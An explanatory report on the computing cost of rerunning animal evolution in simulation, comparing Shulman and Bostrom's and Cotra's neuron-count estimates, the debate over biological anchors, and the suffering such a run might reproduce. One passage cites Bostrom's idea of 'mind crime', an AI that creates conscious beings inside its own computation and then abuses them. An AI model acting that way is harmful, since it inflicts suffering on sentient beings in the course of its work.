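# Rerunning animal evolution in simulation: the computing cost and the suffering it could reproduce

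## What it means to rerun evolution, and why the idea arose

A rerun of evolution is a computer simulation in which populations of creatures with nervous systems vary, compete, reproduce and die, so that selection can repeat what it did on Earth. A simple version would start with worm-like animals, each with a simple nerve net, crawling about a simulated sea floor looking for food. Only the worms that did well would leave offspring, which would differ slightly from their parents, and the program would run until something intelligent appeared. Nobody has run such a simulation at anything near full scale. The idea began as a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. The reasoning was that natural selection made human minds without understanding anything, so a computer that repeated natural selection might make one too. Other writers have since asked what life would be like for the worms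 and their descendants.

A rerun of animal evolution could reasonably start with worms. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the most careful study of the idea, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note that the last ancestor humans share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Life is several times older, but an engineer can skip most of that earlier history because computers run on electricity and don't need the molecules that power a cell.

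However, researchers who skip early evolution and start with worms have to supply by hand whatever the skipped events contributed, and may get it wrong. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), which asks at what point on the tree of life a digital rerun should begin, cites Nick Lane's argument that one such event, the merger of two simple cells into one, had to happen before genomes could grow large. Even with the late start, most of the run would simulate animals that never reason as people do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares evolution to the training of an AI system and places human-level abstract reasoning in less than the last 0.2% of it.

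### Variation, selection and the units of computation

Variation means that offspring differ from their parents and from one another. Selection means that some of those differences lead to more descendants than others. A dog breeder who breeds only from the calmest puppies in each litter is using both. The breeder's rule is a fitness function, which is whatever determines which variants leave descendants.

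In nature, hunger, predators, disease and the choice of mates affect which animals reproduce, without anyone writing a rule for selection. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes evolution as having had no objective function and no designer. The same paper cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued in 1983 that Darwinian selection will emerge wherever there is replication, variation and selection, in any material, biological or not.

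In a computer simulation, a programmer has to build the fitness function. The programmer could score each worm on a maze and copy the best scorers, or build a world with scarce food and predators and let the survivors breed. Both methods are forms of selection, but only the second involves anything resembling being hunted.

The fitness function also uses most of the computing. Copying a simulated genome with a few random changes takes almost no computation. Testing whether the changed genome makes a better brain takes far more because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the test plausibly has to include the brain's development, learning and thinking.

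Estimates of the computation required are given in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 times 2.1. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a computer or a simulated brain. Multiplying the speed by the running time in seconds gives the total. Some papers write FLOPS instead of FLOP/s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

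Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so it could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is more than seventeen orders of magnitude short of the 10^41 FLOP that the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates animal nervous systems have performed since they first evolved.

### The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence

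The idea of spending so much computation on worms comes from an argument that goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he compared thinking machines with aeroplanes. Long before people could fly, birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could do so, and brains show in the same way that matter can think.

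Moravec argued that evolution and engineering face the same problem. Finding the best arrangement of a set of parts means trying a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. A device with 100 parts, each of which could be one of two types, has 2^100 possible designs, or about 10^30, which is too many for any process to try. But if the designer settles ten parts at a time, each stage has only 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities, so ten stages take about 10,000 trials, plus some effort on the overall plan. This method can produce a working device, though probably not the best possible one.

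Evolution worked in stages of this kind, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and engineers can do the same. Moravec concluded that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. He added that large brains had evolved more than once, since octopuses and squid developed theirs independently of the vertebrates. He described a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts to get a lobster out of a corked fishbowl, gripped the bowl, pulled the cork and ate the lobster.

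The argument does not depend on his timetable, which was badly off. He thought that computers were about a million times too slow to match human nervous systems, that electronics could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people within the next decade.

The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do so, people can probably do so within centuries, unless some disaster or decision stops them. The support for the second premise is that evolution had no foresight, so people, who can plan, should get there much faster.

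Chalmers listed several objections to the argument. Evolution may have had supernatural help, an ingredient that no machine can copy, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He answered them by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who accepts one of these objections must deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way.

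This deals well with the possibility of divine intervention, but much less well with the possibility of luck. A one-in-a-trillion run of mutations would still be mechanical, so Chalmers's first premise would remain true. But his second would be doubtful, because engineers who repeated the process could not count on the same luck.

### Which version calls for a rerun

In addressing the problem of luck, Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. Both arguments start from the claim that evolution produced human intelligence and infer that producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. By non-hard they mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the opposite case, workable designs are so rare that evolution finds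 one on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

What they call the argument from problem difficulty then goes like this:

1. If intelligence is non-hard for evolution, building it is not extremely difficult for human engineers.
2. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

Evolution serves here only as evidence about how hard the problem is. Engineers may use any method to solve it and do not have to simulate even simple animals such as worms.

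The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces both steps with a claim about hardware:

1. Before long, computers will be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation as natural selection put into human ancestry.
2. Programs that search by variation and selection will then be able to produce some of what evolution produced, including human-level intelligence.

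Rerunning evolution requires only enough computation, not insight into how minds work. That is a large part of its appeal to anyone who agrees with Chalmers that AI lacked algorithms more than hardware, because a rerun is a way to use hardware to find algorithms.

The argument from problem difficulty needs some reason, independent of evolution, to believe that engineers are good at finding clever solutions. Shulman and Bostrom add that somebody confident enough in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, which would make the evolutionary evidence irrelevant. The argument from evolutionary algorithms avoids this difficulty but requires far more computing power. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward rerun would be out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing power, so its feasibility depended on how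 much of the evolutionary process a clever design could leave out.

Both arguments also face the problem that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, and more evidence of the ordinary kind cannot resolve it. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, we cannot infer from human existence alone whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or almost none.

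The example of aeroplanes supports only the argument from problem difficulty. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary sceptic before the age of flight who points out that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to evolve, and who suspects that engineers will have to do likewise, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers managed to build aeroplanes without such a process. The same might be true of intelligence, in which case rerunning evolution would take a great deal of computing and be unnecessary.

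The evolutionary argument is still widely used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as a common argument that general AI is feasible. Some authors go further and recommend copying evolution's method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that replicating the process that shaped intelligence may be easier than reverse-engineering the brain, and *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* holds that evolutionary dynamics can operate directly in computers.

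### Sentience, wild-animal suffering and mind crime

Whether the worms are more than parts of a search procedure depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The word dates from the 1630s and comes from the Latin for "feeling". Its narrower moral use owes most to the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1975 book *Animal Liberation* made the capacity to suffer or to enjoy life the boundary of moral concern. Singer drew on Jeremy Bentham, who had written that the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

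Chalmers argues instead, in *Reality+*, that any kind of consciousness is enough for a creature to count morally, even if it sees and thinks but never feels pleasure or pain. On either view, the worms mark the point where simulating evolution starts to raise serious ethical issues. Chalmers sees few such issues in simulating the evolution of plants, and thinks they begin when somebody simulates minds.

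Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals living in nature from causes such as hunger, predators, parasites, disease and weather. The subject differs from conservation because it concerns individuals. *What is wild animal suffering?* explains that species and ecosystems are not themselves sentient. A thriving population may contain a great many animals that are doing badly. The concept is fairly new, although Lewis Gompertz and Charles Darwin both wrote about the suffering that natural processes cause. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of animal welfare in nature in 1995, and the American writer Brian Tomasik used the phrase "wild-animal suffering" in the title of a 2009 essay.

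Mind crime is Nick Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for serious wrongs done to sentient beings that exist inside a computation. Bostrom was thinking of wrongs committed by an AI. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes an AI that creates conscious beings within its own mind and may then abuse them. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Mindcrime* lists several ways this could happen by accident. In one, which is close to the subject of this report, an AI works out how intelligent life might arise on other worlds in enough detail that it could end up containing that life. Applying the term to a rerun of evolution by human researchers stretches it a little, since people would be doing on purpose what Bostrom feared an AI might do in passing, but the victims would be in the same position.

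Tomasik (2011) warned in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that a future civilisation with vast computing power might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens are like. Such simulations, he wrote, could reproduce great numbers of wild animals, most of which would die in pain soon after birth.

His warning rests on a premise that nearly everyone who worries about reruns shares, which is that the more faithfully a run copies nature, the more reason there is to think it copies nature's suffering. A run can be faithful to animals' brains, so that whatever goes on in a hurt animal also goes on in the simulated one. It can also be faithful to their lives, so that the simulated animals starve, flee and sicken about as often as real ones did. A run would need a good deal of both kinds of faithfulness to reproduce suffering like nature's. A perfect copy of a fish brain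 might suffer little in a safe tank with plenty of food, and the dots in a crude program probably can't suffer at all, even if they constantly eat each other.

The premise also depends on a computation being able to feel. Bostrom and Shulman hold that it can, because they think the right computational structure is enough for experience, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Other philosophers, including John Searle, deny that reproducing a brain's workings in a computer would give the computer a mind.

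Evolution's success on Earth is good evidence that a rerun would work, but only to the extent that the rerun does what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely mimic nature. They expected an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving to be more efficient. They may well be right, and such an environment might also spare its inhabitants a good deal of suffering. But its designers could no longer cite the history of life as proof that their method works.

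## Counting the computation done by animal nervous systems

The usual way to estimate the computation needed to rerun evolution is to calculate how much computation the original animals' nervous systems performed. This is the number of neurons alive at a typical moment, multiplied by the FLOP/s needed to imitate one neuron and by the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared. The inputs that Shulman and Bostrom chose in 2012 give a total between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, arrived at 10^41. Both estimates cover only brains, so simulating bodies and surroundings would take more computation.

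### An estimate that starts with insects

Shulman and Bostrom begin with insects, which make up much of the animal biomass on land. They use a figure of 10^19 insects from a 1952 publication. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller species may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom assume every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiply this by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans abundant in the sea), which gives 10^25 neurons.

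Humans add very little to this total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 humans, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, so they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons. A simulation with the same proportions would use nearly all its computing on small animals.

The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across a real neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Splitting each neuron into many segments and calculating every segment separately multiplies that figure by 1,000 to 10,000. A program that treats groups of neurons as single units can run on 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

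Shulman and Bostrom imagine a computer that simulates a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than real time. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 10^25 neurons at that speed takes 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s. With the most detailed neuron models, it takes about 10^44 FLOP/s.

Their paper, however, gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure is consistent with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. A computer running at 10^31 FLOP/s could perform only one operation per neuron for every seventeen minutes of an animal's life. Perhaps they subtracted three orders of magnitude from 1 FLOP/s instead of from 1,000, since that would give exactly 10^31, but they don't show their working. The error doesn't change their conclusion that a straightforward rerun was far out of reach.

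These figures are speeds. The total number of operations does not depend on the one-year deadline, because a computer a tenth as fast would perform the same number in ten years.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as single units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
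| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron split into many segments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

### An estimate that starts with worms

Cotra, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (the "TAI" of her title), not to rerun evolution. A transformative AI is one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained one, so she looked in biology for amounts of computation that might be comparable, and called them biological anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. It would be the right comparison if engineers' training methods turned out to be about as efficient as natural selection.

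Her average animal is about as small as a nematode, a kind of worm that is usually tiny. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra allows each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, or roughly one operation per synapse per second. She assumes that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, and that this went on for 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

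Cotra defends using a worm as the average ancestor of humans by arguing that big brains contribute less computation than one might expect. At her figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, slightly less than the 10^25 she estimates for nematodes. There have also been billions of people only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been about as common all along as they are now.

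She is a little inconsistent about the length of time. She dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, which is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, and rounds this down to 10^16. A few lines later she gives the time as about a billion years, which would be 3 × 10^16 seconds. Without the rounding, the total would be 2 × 10^41 or 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which is a trivial change in an estimate this rough.

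Her estimate of evolution's computing, the best known, takes its animal numbers from *How many wild animals are there?*, a census Brian Tomasik keeps on his website, Reducing Suffering. He puts the world's nematodes at 10^20 to 10^22 and describes his figures as amateur estimates. Tomasik counts individual animals because they may be able to suffer and he cares about what they feel.

### Why the totals differ

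A *C. elegans* worm has 302 neurons. If Cotra's average animal has about the same number, her 10^21 animals have 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, at about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom assume roughly 30 times as many neurons, running for three times as long.

The low end of their range is 1 FLOP/s per neuron, a thirty-third of Cotra's figure. This gives a total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP, compared with her 10^41. The totals are close partly by accident, because their higher neuron count almost cancels the lower figure per neuron, leaving only the factor of three for time.

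At the high end there is no such cancellation. Simulating a neuron as many segments takes up to 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, about 360 million times Cotra's allowance, and the total is between ten and eleven orders of magnitude above hers. The computation per neuron accounts for more than eight of those orders of magnitude. Better animal counts could therefore change the total by a factor of perhaps 30, while a better understanding of what a neuron does could change it by a factor of hundreds of millions.

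If the only aim is intelligence, there is some reason to favour the models that need less computation, because artificial neural networks do a great deal with units much simpler than Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. A simulation meant to reproduce whatever goes on inside a real animal might need the more computationally demanding models.

### Counts and guesses

Nematodes are the best-counted animals in either estimate. Van den Hoogen and colleagues (2019), whose figure Reducing Suffering quotes, estimated that the world's surface soils hold 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, give or take about 15%, or 57 billion for every person (NTU 2019). Counts from the sea floor are less precise, but a world total near 10^21 looks about right, so Cotra's population figure is still a good estimate of the number of animals alive today.

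The soil survey also found that nematodes are most abundant in the boreal forests and tundra of the north, whereas animals above ground are most abundant in the tropics. Extrapolating from a few familiar places, as was done for the insect count, could easily have given the opposite result for nematodes.

The entomologist C. B. Williams made the classic estimate of the number of insects on Earth in 1960, and Tomasik reproduces his reasoning. Researchers at Rothamsted, an experimental station in southeast England, had extracted insects from the top few inches of soil. As their technique improved, their count rose from 20 million per acre to between 200 and 400 million, or about 5 to 10 insects per square centimetre. Williams applied this density to the Earth's whole land surface and got 8 × 10^18. He then allowed for places with few insects, such as Greenland, and settled on 10^18 as a working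 figure, with 10^17 and 10^19 as the likely limits. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 is at the top of his range.

Tomasik suspects that the Rothamsted counts included mites and springtails, which make up most of the arthropods in soil (arthropods include insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans). Assuming that each of them has a fruit fly's brain overestimates their computation. A 2018 census by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo also gives a figure of 10^18 land arthropods, but it used Williams as a source, so it doesn't independently confirm his estimate.

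The table below combines animal numbers from the 2018 census with rough brain sizes. For arthropods, these range from a few thousand neurons for a small insect to 100,000 for a fruit fly. The brain sizes are assumptions, since researchers have counted neurons in only a few species.

| Animals | Number alive | Assumed neurons each | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 300 | 3 × 10^23 |
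| Sea arthropods | 10^20 | 3,000 to 100,000 | 3 × 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Land arthropods | 10^18 | 3,000 to 100,000 | 3 × 10^21 to 10^23 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 10 million | 10^22 |
| Humans | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^21 |

On these figures, the world has between 6 × 10^23 and 10^25 neurons. Cotra's estimate for worms is just below that range, and Shulman and Bostrom's total is at the top. Most of the uncertainty comes from copepods and other small sea creatures. Shulman and Bostrom guessed a factor of ten to cover them, while Cotra left them out.

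Leaving out arthropods could substantially lower Cotra's total. Her numbers imply about 10^4 FLOP/s for a human neuron, compared with 33 for a worm neuron, because human neurons have many more synapses. If an arthropod neuron falls in between, at 100 to 1,000 FLOP/s, including arthropods would multiply her total by between four and a thousand.

There are no counts of past populations. Both estimates treat today's numbers as typical of the whole period, although insects appeared only about 400 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom use a period of a billion years, which they note is longer than nervous systems have existed.

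The amount of computation per neuron is a different sort of guess, because neurons don't perform floating-point operations that an instrument could measure. The figure is the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to imitate a neuron accurately enough for the simulation's purpose, so it varies with that purpose.

The 10^41 FLOP covers far more than the computing done by our ancestors. Cotra calls her 10^21 worms ancestors, but that is about the number of nematodes of every species alive today. Very few of the animals alive at any given time have human descendants, so the direct human line did only a small part of the computing. But a programmer starting with worms could not know in advance which line to keep, and much of the selection came from the other animals, as rivals, predators and prey.

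### A soft ceiling on the cost of training

Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and gave each a weight. The lowest estimate, around 10^28 FLOP, came from comparing training to a single human upbringing. Four others, between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, were based on different ways of training a network somewhat more powerful than a human brain. She gave a weight of 10% to the evolution anchor, which had the highest estimate, and another 10% to the possibility that the true requirement was even higher.

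She was about 90% confident that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, which is what people mean by calling the anchor a soft ceiling. She thought a critic could reasonably put the chance of needing more at 25%, but she could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

One of her reasons was that AI had already matched some animal skills, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used to produce them. The program AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her figures, the world's animals perform that much computation in a fraction of a second, so if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She also pointed out that 10^41 FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford. Few experts had thought about training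 on that scale, so few had grounds to be sure it would fail.

Cotra expected engineers to improve on natural selection in several ways, for instance by using smaller populations. As a commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* observed, she could have divided the figure by some factor to account for this, but she left it unchanged and treated it as a soft upper bound. Part of her reason was that the count might have left out some necessary computation. In very simple animals, for example, simulating the DNA properly might take more computation than simulating the few neurons. She admitted that letting this possible undercount offset the expected efficiency gains was a fudge, and that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others.

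The figure is much weaker as an upper bound on the computation an actual rerun would need. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and it covers only one planet's worth of evolution, which might not be enough.

Cotra combined her six hypotheses with forecasts of spending, chip prices and progress in training methods, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay on the debate, explains that the dates mattered because Open Philanthropy probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, and the report was likely to influence how it spent millions of dollars.

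### Whether biology is any guide

The best-known attack on the method is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which presents imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can.) In a scene set around 2006, someone on the internet has added up all the computation done by brains before modern humans, got 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI is a long way off.

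Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one uses can't be used to estimate how much the other needs. He draws an analogy with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People recognize that this is absurd because they know something about how bodies and chips use energy. He thinks they would find the comparison of computation just as absurd if they knew how brains compute and how the first AGI will.

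Yudkowsky also argued that the evolutionary figure was more likely to be too high than too low, because knowledge about how to design minds tends to grow, which reduces the computation needed. A researcher in 1960 with unlimited hardware might have had no quicker method than a giant evolutionary tournament among programs, which would have required 10^43 operations. By 2021 researchers had gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its settings to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky estimated that this had lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude. He thought anyone could have predicted that a method needing less computation than evolution would be found, even though hardly anyone could have predicted gradient descent in particular.

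Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report was useful for bounding the date of transformative AI, and that Yudkowsky had criticised it as if it were meant to pinpoint the date. Cotra had argued that by the time one expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. A new method would then bring AI sooner, which is compatible with an upper bound on the date. Karnofsky conceded that the report gave people who expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

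Yudkowsky's dialogue had already touched on this reply. When asked whether the calculation at least gave a soft upper bound, he said it did so only if the method could work at all, which he doubted. He guessed that a GPT-type language model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. His imaginary opponent objected that he could not call the estimate too high and also deny that it was a ceiling. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection had some merit and restated his position as two claims, that biological estimates tell us very little about dates and that Cotra's dates were too late for other reasons.

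The point about different uses of computation is a strong criticism of using this number for forecasting, but a much weaker one of using it to estimate how much computing a rerun would need. Anyone who plans to simulate nematodes needs to know how much computing they do, even though that may not help predict when engineers will build AGI. Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the method would work is also weaker here, since evolution worked once, though possibly with luck that a second run would not have.

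### What happened to the forecast

AI developers have never come close to using as much computation as the evolution anchor. Epoch AI, which researches trends in computing, noted in 2022 that training Google's language model PaLM had taken about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude less than the anchor.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander found most of the forecast impressive. Cotra had expected AI to improve mainly through more computation, and she closely predicted how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. But her central date in the early 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him. By 2026, most people in the debate expected AGI somewhere between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

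He blamed the error mostly on Cotra's estimate of how fast researchers learn to get the same performance from less computation. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Matching an old image classifier turned out to be an easy task with little room left for improvement, and methods at the frontier improved much faster. She had expected computation, adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

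The evolution anchor itself had little to do with the mistake. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so that a forecast using only the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, would have given almost the same dates. (He gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41. He also agrees with her that animals other than nematodes are a rounding error, which the numbers of sea arthropods make doubtful.)

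His verdict on Yudkowsky was mixed. No new paradigm had replaced the scaling of neural networks, and models did not stall shortly after GPT-3. This doesn't test Yudkowsky's guess exactly, because developers also changed their methods, notably by letting models compute for longer before answering. But Yudkowsky had been right that AI would probably come sooner than Cotra's median. Yudkowsky was still pressing the point in December 2025, when he wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that bad timelines, such as Cotra's, had controlled funding.

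Alexander's figures also show that capable AI needed far less computation than the evolution anchor. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The raw computation available for training then grew about 3.6-fold a year, reaching roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026, nearly fifteen orders of magnitude below the anchor. In early 2026 AI systems could already do many tasks that take people hours, and by the end of the year the best systems often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

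Those language models learned from text written by people whose intelligence had already evolved, an advantage that evolution's worms lacked. The models' success suggests that building capable AI does not require rerunning evolution. But a better way of training language models does not reduce the arithmetic needed to simulate 10^21 worms. Anyone who reran evolution now would more likely want to learn about evolution itself than to build AI, and would have less reason to accept shortcuts that made the simulated animals unlike real ones.

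## The cost of bodies, surroundings and energy

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the neurons of 10^21 worms. But a worm's neurons respond to what it touches and smells, which depends on where it has just crawled, so a program can't calculate what the neurons do without also simulating the worm's body and surroundings. The body must include muscles and some equivalent of hunger and illness. The surroundings must include soil or water, weather, food, predators, and the microbes that infect the animals and rot their food.

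Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, compares the problem to running AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which requires a simulated Go board as well as a neural network. He otherwise finds the argument from evolution forceful, and accepts that a literal rerun would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. But he argues that 10^41 FLOP is the wrong estimate for a literal rerun, and could be off by many orders of magnitude.

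Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection in her April 2022 *A review of the Bio Anchors report*. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 survey of such criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, she thinks a rerun would need a world about as complex as the Earth, bodies to connect brains to that world, and a set of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution drew on.

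Lin thought simulating the world and the bodies might take a large share of the computation, but she didn't expect this to be an obstacle because virtual reality was already good enough. The brain designs may be harder. Brains change their wiring during life and rely heavily on feedback, and nobody knows how to write down the full range of designs that evolution could reach. If the simulated genomes can't describe the right kind of brain, no amount of computing will find it. One commenter replied that, given the history of AI, it was hard to give this worry even a 5% chance of being right. But that history shows what engineers can build, and is much weaker evidence about what mutations in a simulated genome would produce.

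### How detailed the surroundings must be

Sempere gave two examples of simulated worlds that need very different amounts of computing power. The video game Minecraft runs on a home computer with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion weather supercomputer runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and simulates only the atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals from examples like these. If the Minecraft computer ran for all 10^16 seconds of animal evolution, it would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP. An older machine that simulated the global atmosphere, at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would perform 4 × 10^29 FLOP. This is an overestimate, because that machine simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes and so would not need to run for the full period. Even the £1.2 billion supercomputer would add only 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's figure.

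Because the first of these totals covers only a single copy of the game, it makes the computing needed for the surroundings look negligible. If 10^21 worms shared one copy of Minecraft, each worm would get about one operation every 60 years. The program can calculate a region's weather once and use it for all the animals there, but it has to calculate separately what each animal touches, eats and runs away from.

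A commenter on Sempere's post offered a better reply, which divides a fixed amount of computation across the Earth's surface. In Cotra's estimate, brains use 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second, so using another 4 × 10^24 for the surroundings would hardly change the total. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^14 square metres, which leaves about 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre, or nearly 10^12 for each 10 m × 10 m square. That is slightly more than Minecraft needs. The commenter compared it to a high-end graphics card and thought it was probably enough.

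The same budget provides little computing per worm. The average square would contain 200 million worms, with about 4,000 FLOP/s each for everything outside their brains. Giving every worm even a modest graphics card of its own, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter didn't think worms mattered that much, and preferred one card per human-sized creature. The original budget could give ten billion such creatures around 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic scenery.

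The worms are hard to dismiss in this way, since a rerun begins with little else and they account for nearly all the computation in Cotra's estimate. But most worms have no eyes, so they don't need scenery. 4,000 FLOP/s might be enough to update the temperature, a few chemical concentrations and the pressure on a worm's skin several times a second. If so, the surroundings would take less computation than the brains. Cotra made a similar guess on different grounds, noting that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games do.

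The budget is least convincing for microbes. The world has roughly 10^30 bacteria, about a billion for every nematode. Using just one FLOP per second for each would bring the total to 10^46 FLOP. A program could use less computing by treating bacteria as a density, like the salt in seawater, but then diseases would not evolve along with the animals they infect unless a programmer added that some other way. Another commenter pointed out that organisms also compute a great deal outside their neurons, for example in their immune systems.

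Sempere reports a conversation in which Misha Yagudin suggested a scale for judging such omissions. An extra 10% would be lost in the model's imprecision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster. On this scale, leaving out sensory surroundings for worms is probably harmless, and leaving out individually simulated bacteria is halfway to a disaster.

Sempere proposed settling the matter by finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then estimating the computing power needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on the first step and made almost no progress. They couldn't decide how far to shrink the planet, for example, because a smaller one has fewer habitats and fewer mutations. They also noticed that success would partly defeat the purpose, because the estimate would then depend on somebody's guess about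 what evolution didn't need.

### Simulating every atom

One way to avoid guessing is to simulate everything. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the blogger Meandering Moose argues that a count of evolution's computing should not single out neurons. Counting neural computation makes sense within one animal's life, because brain activity is what makes the animal cleverer. But evolution changes DNA through survival and reproduction, which depend on an animal's heart, gut and surroundings as well as its brain.

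The post therefore counts atoms. It allows 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, and multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment, which gives 10^44 atoms. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. (The post prints 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but its own factors give these figures.)

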